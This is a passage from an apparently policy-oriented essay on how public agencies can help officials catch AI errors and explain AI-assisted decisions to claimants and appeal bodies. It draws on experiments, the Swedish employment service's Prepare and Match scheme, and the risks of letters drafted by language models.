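People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback (Hedges' g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did slightly better (g = 0.30), though the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results may mean that explanations become useful once people have learned which ones tend to accompany wrong answers.

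That is plausible, but only 24 results came from conditions with both. None of the papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The effects kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time.

Public agencies would find it harder than researchers to provide this feedback. A benefits office may know within weeks whether a flagged claim contained an overpayment, but a job counsellor has to wait a year to learn whether someone stayed unemployed. Officials also learn about overpayments the program missed only if the office investigates some unflagged claims at random, which takes staff time and burdens people who did nothing to attract suspicion.

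### Training on known failures

An agency can also teach officials where a system goes wrong. Staff at the Canadian child welfare agency, for example, could learn to look out for notes that use only a hospital's initials.

There is little direct evidence that showing officials an AI's weaknesses helps them notice its errors. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tobias Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an older experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. This suggests that training should include failures from the start.

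The agency first has to test the system on its own files to find the failures, and it must update the training whenever the supplier changes the model. Officials may also overlook new errors while watching for the ones they learned about.

None of the experiments described here compared serving officials who had one of the five remedies with officials who didn't. The best recent numbers come from lay people who counted dots or priced houses. An agency that adopts one of these remedies should therefore treat it as a trial.

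### What experts and officials ask for

Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, combined reviews of earlier research with a field study of scientists and software developers. She concludes that experts find AI explanations frustrating, too technical or irrelevant to their task, and often ignore them. She recommends training and continuing contact with developers before an organisation relies on explanations. A related report on the public sector, *Explainability in Expert Contexts* (2024), adds that experts such as social workers often can't judge whether to trust an output, and that AI systems can't account for unique cases.

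In a workshop by Weitz and colleagues, five Estonian employment consultants and case managers asked for something simpler than most researchers offer. They wanted a few sentences of text that they could open when needed, because their software already showed them so many graphics. They also wanted suggestions for each client that they could copy into an action plan with one click, and a way to add what they knew about the client. They rarely used the forecasts in meetings because they could not explain them to clients.

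Some of these wishes fit the evidence better than others. Letting consultants add their own knowledge would bring in information the model lacks. One-click copying would save time but also make it easier to pass on a bad suggestion. Consultants drafted texts explaining, for example, that having no driving licence lowers the chance of finding work in a rural area. A consultant could repeat that to a client, but it wouldn't help her find out whether the forecast is wrong for that client. The participants also thought the system worked well, partly because it usually agreed with them, but agreement is weak evidence if both make the same mistakes.

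Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, provide a more systematic list. They showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock AI system, asked what they would do with it, and produced a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. The table shows four of the 12, with examples added for a benefits office:

| Kind of information | Actions the interviewees linked to it | Possible use in a benefits office |
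|---|---|---|
| References to trusted outside sources | Compare the output with other knowledge, consult a colleague | Open the regulation on late reporting |
| Sources of the data and how the system uses them | Set expectations, decide whether to use the system | Learn that the tool does not read emails |
| Other users' experiences | Understand others' choices, compare outcomes | See why a colleague overruled a similar flag |
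| Ways to get help or report a problem | Contact someone and get an error corrected | Report a missing document and get a reply the same day |

The interviewees mentioned outside sources most often, which fits the argument that people need something to check an output against. They also wanted help quickly, and one doctor expected an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes.

Most of the actions in the catalogue are changes in what people understand or believe. The researchers counted 2,190 mentions of these changes, compared with 200 of actions within the system and 270 of actions outside it. One doctor, asked how they would use information about the model's variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." The catalogue counts this as an action, but more trust is harmful if the output is wrong. The catalogue can help an agency state what it expects officials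 to do with each piece of information. The agency then has to test whether they do it and whether their decisions improve. Mansi and colleagues use child welfare only as a worked example and interviewed no welfare staff.

People may not prefer the designs that help them most. Participants in the patrol experiment found charts useful even though the charts did not improve their decisions. People also tend to dislike having to think before they see the AI's answer, although doing so can make them less likely to accept errors. An agency that chooses a design by asking its staff which one they prefer may reject the more effective one.

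### Targets, permission and blame

Even a good design won't help officials notice errors if they have no time to use it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, time pressure made medical professionals anchor more strongly on the AI's estimates, while those who reported more experience relied on them less. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

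Caseload targets affect whether officials have time to check an AI's answers. An official who must close 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If checking the AI's answer takes five minutes, she has seven left for the rest of the file. An agency that wants her to check has to lower the target or tell her which claims she may leave unchecked.

Many systems make it easier to agree with the AI than to overrule it. If accepting an output takes one click and overruling it requires a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy official has a reason to accept doubtful outputs. Agencies could ask for a short justification in both cases, or review a random sample of agreements as closely as they review overrides.

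Officials need more than formal permission to overrule the AI. A manual that allows overrides will have little effect if everyone in the office knows that managers dislike them. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, notes that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, which depends on conventions and informal conversations among staff. He argues that people need real autonomy, a clear view of the work and feedback on its results. His case studies come from machine maintenance, so they don't show how a benefits office would provide these conditions.

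Blame can have the same effect as a target. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong. If wrongly overruling it and wrongly following it are equally harmful, she should overrule it. But suppose her superiors would blame her three times as much for wrongly overruling it as for wrongly following it. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she overrules the AI and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows it. To minimize blame, she would overrule the AI only if she was more than 75% sure that it was wrong.

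The numbers are invented, and none of the studies described here measured how blame affects overrides in a public agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability and other factors. Removing accountability altogether could make matters worse, since people who feel accountable tend to examine their decisions more carefully. A better rule is to judge an official by what she could have known and checked when she decided. If she read the correspondence, found the March email and recorded why she rejected the AI's proposal, her superiors should not penalise her even if a later document proves the AI right. They should also be willing to question a colleague who accepted a correct proposal without opening the file.

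## What must the person affected and the appeal body be told?

After an official decides a case, she has to explain the decision to the person affected and, if that person objects, to the appeal body. Neither of them saw what was on her screen.

### Explanations that an official can pass on

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors wanted explanations that helped them check the AI against their own judgement. But the five bank employees had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved or refused their loans. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an *explainer-of-record*. One loan officer recalled that he could only apologise when two friends in very similar situations applied for loans and only one was approved.

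Such workers need what the researchers call *relay-capable* explanations, which they can use when talking to the customer. These cover the grounds for the decision, the alternatives, and what would have to change for a different result. The bank employees also wanted a way to correct the system. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The system gave the managers little opportunity to record this, and a better explanation would have made the refusals clearer but not fairer.

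Five bank employees are a small sample, none of them worked for a public agency, and nobody tested whether customers did better with such explanations. But the Estonian employment consultants had a similar complaint about their forecasts. A benefits official must also pass on the legal ground for the decision.

### One refusal, written twice

Suppose the claimant who has to repay part of her April benefit asks the office to cancel the repayment. An official who still doesn't know about the March email refuses. The office could base its letter on the factors that raised her score:

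> We compared your information with data from other claims, and our assessment is that we cannot grant your request. The main factors in this assessment were your change of income, your number of addresses and your missing document.

Or it could give the fact, the rule and the remedy:

> We refuse your request to cancel the repayment of €180 for April. Your payslips show that your pay rose on 3 March. Under section 12 of the Benefits Act, we may recover an overpayment if you reported a change of income more than 14 days after it happened. Our records show that you reported it on 6 May. If you told us earlier, please send us the email, letter or other proof of the date. You can appeal to the Benefits Tribunal within 30 days. A computer program selected your claim for review and another summarised your correspondence. An official made this decision.

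A claimant who receives the letter about factors might assume that her second address is the problem and spend a week proving that she has moved out. If she takes the letter to a social counsellor, he can't help much because he doesn't know which rule the office applied.

The letter with the rule contains a mistake, since she reported the change in March, but she can see the mistake, find her email and send it. The counsellor can check whether section 12 has an exception, for example for people in hospital. If she did report the change in May, she learns that arguing about her address won't help.

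The office could improve this letter by listing the documents it considered, so that the claimant can notice that her emails are missing.

### What the Swedish employment service told jobseekers

The Swedish Public Employment Service sent jobseekers letters much like the one about factors. In 2020 it launched Prepare and Match, a scheme in which outside providers train or guide jobseekers, and used a computer program to recommend who should take part. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, worked out how the program operated from documents, emails and 15 interviews. The agency refused them access to the model, citing the risk of manipulation and cyberattacks.

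A neural network first estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. It was trained on 1.1 million profiles and used facts such as age, education and the unemployment rate in the person's postal area. The program then combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed, and applied thresholds that the agency set partly to suit its budget and participation targets. It classed the person as too near the job market to need the scheme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market. In cases close to a threshold, the program sometimes reversed the result at random so that the agency could study the scheme's effects.

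Caseworkers saw the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. Jobseekers saw only four factors, such as "your city of residence", with no explanation of how each had affected the result. Neither group learned the estimated chance of finding work, the thresholds or the system's accuracy.

Caseworkers formally made the decisions, but the agency told them to follow the recommendation in most cases and not to change the wording of the letter. To overrule a negative recommendation, they had to contact a special working group, which rarely allowed exceptions. They were therefore close to being explainers-of-record. One caseworker told evaluators that staff sometimes couldn't tell what had determined the outcome.

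Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, analysed the wording of the letters and found several ways they could mislead. The letters introduced the factors with "in your case", but the program put the length of unemployment first for everyone, even though the estimated chance of finding a job probably mattered more for people who had long been out of work.

The other factors explained only the estimated chance of finding work, not the whole decision. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance. The program considers her too near the job market because she lost her job so recently. If her age lowered the estimate, the letter would still list age as a factor in the assessment that she was near the job market, even though it had counted against that assessment.

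The agency also ranked these factors with LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one around a single case. LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, so even the order of the factors was unreliable.

The phrase "too far away from the job market" also described only the jobseeker, although the agency's budget helped determine the cutoff. If the agency moved a threshold, it could refuse someone it would have accepted a month earlier, and the letter would not mention the change. The letter would not mention the random reversals either, so a person whose result the program had reversed could receive a list of factors that had pointed to the opposite result.

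Knowing how close they were to the threshold would have helped people decide whether to object. Berman and colleagues point out that two long-term unemployed people with estimated chances of 5% and 45% could both count as too far away. The second would have narrowly missed a place and had a better case for an exception, but neither she nor her caseworker would have known how close she was.

They also could not know how often the system was wrong. In the agency's own test on past cases, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 57% for random guesses. Among young people, it was right only 56% of the time. The test covered only whether people needed support, not whether Prepare and Match was the right kind of support.

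Berman contrasts these letters with a model letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about reducing a disability benefit. The letter states that the recipient must have lost at least half of her capacity to work, but that she has worked 24 hours a week for more than three months. She can dispute the number of hours, or argue that they don't show what she can do.

The employment service can't simply copy that letter, because its decisions depend on a score and the number of available places, but it could be open about both. Berman suggests telling a jobseeker, for example, that her estimated need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the scheme currently accepts people between 3 and 7. She would then know that the agency had set a limit and how close her score was to it.

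A simpler model would also let the agency state accurately how each fact had counted. The agency tested two simpler models on the same data, and they were right 66% and 74% of the time, so its opaque model had no clear advantage in accuracy. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five variables, which fits on one page. One variable is whether the jobseeker is an immigrant from a non-Western country. A jobseeker who sees that can object to the use of the variable itself, which she could hardly do if it were one of dozens of inputs to a neural network.

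Berman studied the text of the letters and did not ask jobseekers how they understood them. He also examined only the first version of the scheme, which the agency replaced in April 2023. People the agency turned down received a written statement only if they asked for one, so some may never have seen even the four factors.

A refusal should also mention any other help available. According to the newsletter Werket (2025), since March 2024 the agency has had a separate service for long-term unemployed people it considers too far from the job market for the second version of Prepare and Match. Someone told only that she is "too far away" may not realise that she could ask for the separate service.

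### What experiments on citizens' trust measure

Most experiments on explanations for the public test whether people trust a decision more when it is explained to them. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the effects of making an algorithm accessible to outsiders and of explaining its decision. One scenario was a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other was suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

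The experiment in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* found that explaining the decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. Part of the effect extended to the human decision-maker, but the results differed between the two scenarios. *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China and again found that explanations increased trust. Unlike in the original, accessibility also affected trust, and the effects were greater where officials had more discretion.

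*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations for a tool that the Dutch police use to advise people whether to report online fraud. Participants used a mock version and all received the same recommendation. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some saw an explanation of the procedure, some the grounds for the recommendation, and some both. All three increased trust, with little difference between them. In the second, with 1,005 people, adding instructions on what to do instead had a small further effect.

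The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), reports that explanations also made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that seeing a government try to explain may be enough to increase people's trust in it. If so, an agency could gain trust with an explanation that tells people nothing useful.

These experiments measured trust, but none tested whether the decisions were correct or whether people could recognise a wrong one. If the letter about factors and the letter with the rule both persuade the claimant to trust the office, both have increased trust in a wrong decision, and she may repay €180 that she doesn't owe. To find out whether its letters work, an office should test them with both correct and incorrect refusals. A good letter would increase challenges to the incorrect refusals without increasing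 challenges to the correct ones.

The police used the research to rewrite the tool's advice against filing a report. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* explains that the new texts give a specific reason, such as that the police list the web shop as trustworthy or that the buyer hasn't waited long enough. With the old texts, 72% of people who received this advice filed a report anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% did so after seeing a specific reason.

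The two figures are hard to compare because the 72% were real users, many of whom had presumably lost money, while the participants in the experiment had not. A fall in reports is also good only if the advice is right. If the police list is out of date and the shop has started cheating its customers, a convincing explanation will discourage victims from reporting it. But the specific ground lets a buyer notice that she has in fact waited long enough. The experiments did not measure how often either happens.

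Managers who choose a letter because it reassures them may also overestimate how much it will reassure the people who receive it. In *Algorithmic governance* (2025), an experiment on child protection decisions in Finland, 842 senior administrators and 3,245 citizens considered the use of algorithms more legitimate when it was transparent and when it left discretion to humans. Both effects were larger among the administrators.

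### What the appeal body needs

An appeal body needs more detail than a letter can hold. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* reports a similar conclusion from Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, which found that the same information can't serve citizens, regulators, journalists and politicians. For the claimant's appeal, the office would have to keep the following:

| Record | What it shows the appeal body | In the claimant's case |
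|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the system used wrong or incomplete data | A change of income dated May, and no March email among the documents the assistant read |
| Output | What the system proposed and how it explained this | A summary stating that she reported late |
| Version | Which model, rules and thresholds applied that day | The points table and the threshold of 40 points |
| What the official saw | Whether she could have noticed the mistake | The summary and the payslips, but not the mailbox |
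| Why she followed or overruled the output | Whether she made her own judgement | "Followed: the May entry is the only report on file" |

The last entry would immediately show that the official mistook the date a clerk recorded the change for the date the claimant reported it. She needs only a sentence to record her reason, but she has to write it when she decides. If she explains the decision six months later, after reading the appeal, she may honestly remember a better reason than the one she had.

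The office also has to save the output, because it may not be able to recreate it later. The Swedish agency adjusted its thresholds from time to time, so the same jobseeker could get a different result a few months later. When Berman and colleagues asked for more detailed figures on the system's accuracy, the agency replied that it had not saved the original data. An appeal body that has to run the program again would be reviewing a new output instead of the one the official saw.

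The person affected and the appeal body must also be able to work from the same version of the decision. An inspection of the Swedish employment service in May 2025 found that its decisions in several types of case existed in two versions, one for the person affected and one for internal use. The Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) strongly criticised the practice in *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt*. If an appeal body reads only the internal version, the person may argue against reasons that the agency no longer relies on.

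The record can influence the appeal body, so a tribunal member, like the official, should form a view from the original documents before reading the AI's output.

### When understanding is not enough

People affected by a decision need a way to contest it as well as an explanation. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) uses interviews and workshops to study what people without a technical background need for both. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), 14 experts on AI regulation gave advice for an affected person and a public agency in a welfare allocation case. People in law, technology and administration understand "explainability" and "contestability" differently, which motivated the study.

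For the Swedish scheme, Berman proposes letting jobseekers ask the system questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" A jobseeker might learn that she would qualify for the scheme there. But if she stays where she is and the working group refuses to make an exception, she still has no place in the scheme, even though she understands the decision better. If she can appeal but gets no explanation, she has to guess what to object to.

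Social counsellors could help with both. A claimant sees only her own letter, while a counsellor may see dozens. If five of his clients reported a pay rise promptly and the office recorded all five reports weeks later, he has reason to suspect a fault in how it records them. Separate appeals might correct each client's file but leave the fault in place. An agency could give counsellors a contact who can investigate such patterns, and the counsellors could go to the ombudsman if nothing happens.

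### Reasons drafted by a language model

A language model can write a convincing letter for a decision that nobody has properly considered. Suppose the official accepts the assistant's proposal without checking it and asks for a letter. The assistant writes one that cites section 12, the payslips and the May entry. This letter could be identical to one written by an official who had read everything, so neither the claimant nor the appeal body can tell from it how the office reached its decision.

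The official could test how much the draft proves by asking the assistant for a letter that grants the claimant's request instead. The second letter might point out that the May entry shows only when a clerk recorded the change. If both letters are equally convincing, she can't treat the quality of either as evidence that the decision is right. In this case, the second letter would also show her what she still has to check.

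Defenders of such drafts can reply that the letters agencies send now are often worse. When the Swedish employment service removed a woman from its register, it wrote that she had stopped being in contact, although she had been in contact throughout. The agency told JO (2025) that its software offered only eight reasons and none suited her case. In another case, JO found that the full reasons did not fit in the decision document because of the software's character limit. An assistant that wrote about each person's circumstances could avoid both problems.

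This is a good argument for individual letters, but those two faults came from the software, and the agency could have fixed them with a larger text box. The assistant helps by saving time. An official with 12 minutes for a case might leave the box nearly empty, but she could check a draft written by the assistant in that time.

The risk is lower if she decides first. She would note the facts she has established, the evidence for each and the provision she applied, and the assistant would write the letter from those notes alone. She would then check that the letter gives no grounds that are not in her notes. The office should keep the notes with the letter so that an appeal body can compare the two.

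The program that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built to test benefit notices against legal rules could provide another check. It should reject the letter about factors, because a second address is not a ground for recovery under section 12. But it would accept the letter with the rule if the file gave 6 May as the report date. It also couldn't check whether the official had decided for the reasons in the letter.

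Before adopting the drafted letters, the office could compare them with its standard ones. It would take closed cases, put a wrong date or amount in some of the letters, and ask people to play the recipient, using the matching documents. If these people find more of the mistakes in the drafted letters than in the standard ones, and don't raise more objections to the correct ones, the drafts are an improvement.
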